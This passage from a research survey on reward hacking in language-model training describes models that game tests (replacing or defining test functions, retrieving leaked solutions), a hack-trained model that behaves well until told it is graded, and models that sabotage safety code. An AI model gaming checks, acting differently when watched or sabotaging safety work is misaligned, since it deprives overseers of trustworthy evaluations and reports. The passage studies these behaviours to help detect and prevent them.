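Stopping training early has a similar drawback. In the first LeetCode study, a developer could have avoided most of the hacking by stopping before step 80, but would also have lost anything useful the model might have learned later. The right stopping point varies between runs, and recognising it requires a strong check on a few outputs.

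Demonstrations can limit hacking more selectively. *Right in the Right Way* describes VARL, which combines the automatic reward with a learned reward for resembling demonstrated solutions. On Countdown-Code, VARL nearly matched the accuracy of training on the true reward, with very little hacking, even though 10% of the demonstrations were hacks. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, a much smaller share was enough to start widespread hacking. The results probably differ because VARL keeps comparing the policy with the demonstrations, and a policy that hacks most of the time no longer resembles them.

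*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also reports that adding a term to the training objective reduced test replacement from 49.8% of answers to almost zero while largely preserving the accuracy gained in training. Without that term, hacking reached 53.6% even when the prompt explicitly prohibited it.

### When misconduct depends on being graded

The effects of exploitable training may also depend on whether the model appears to be under test. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus on the most exploitable environments they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks. On alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded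 and making the grader visible.

One explanation is *reward-seeking*, OpenAI's term for when a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model could behave well in ordinary conversations and still look for a new loophole in the next graded task. The experiment did not compare training with and without repaired checks, so it does not show whether closing the loopholes would have prevented this.

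Learning to hack can also affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues cite earlier Anthropic research in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. Developers need to test repaired models both with and without signs of grading, because good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in the other.

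### Why hacking rates are hard to compare

Published hacking rates use different denominators. *Maco-RL* (2026) found that, during an early training run in one environment, models retrieved existing solutions in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The second figure, the hacked share, is higher because at most 29% of attempts earned any reward. The developers then removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

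Studies also define hacking differently. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. The LeetCode prompt has no explicit rule against defining the test function, so the same behaviour might count as a hack in one study and not in another. UK AISI uses a language model to detect cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases.

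The measured rate of hacking also depends on the tasks, because a model gains nothing from honest work on impossible problems and has little reason to hack easy ones. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) argues that models increasingly cheat on tests. Even if that is right, researchers cannot attribute a difference in hacking between two commercial models to better checks, because the models also differ in size, training data and other aspects of training. A better monitor can also raise the reported rate without any change in the model. To isolate the effect of a check, researchers need to train copies of the same model with and without it, then examine both with a strong check that neither copy trained against.
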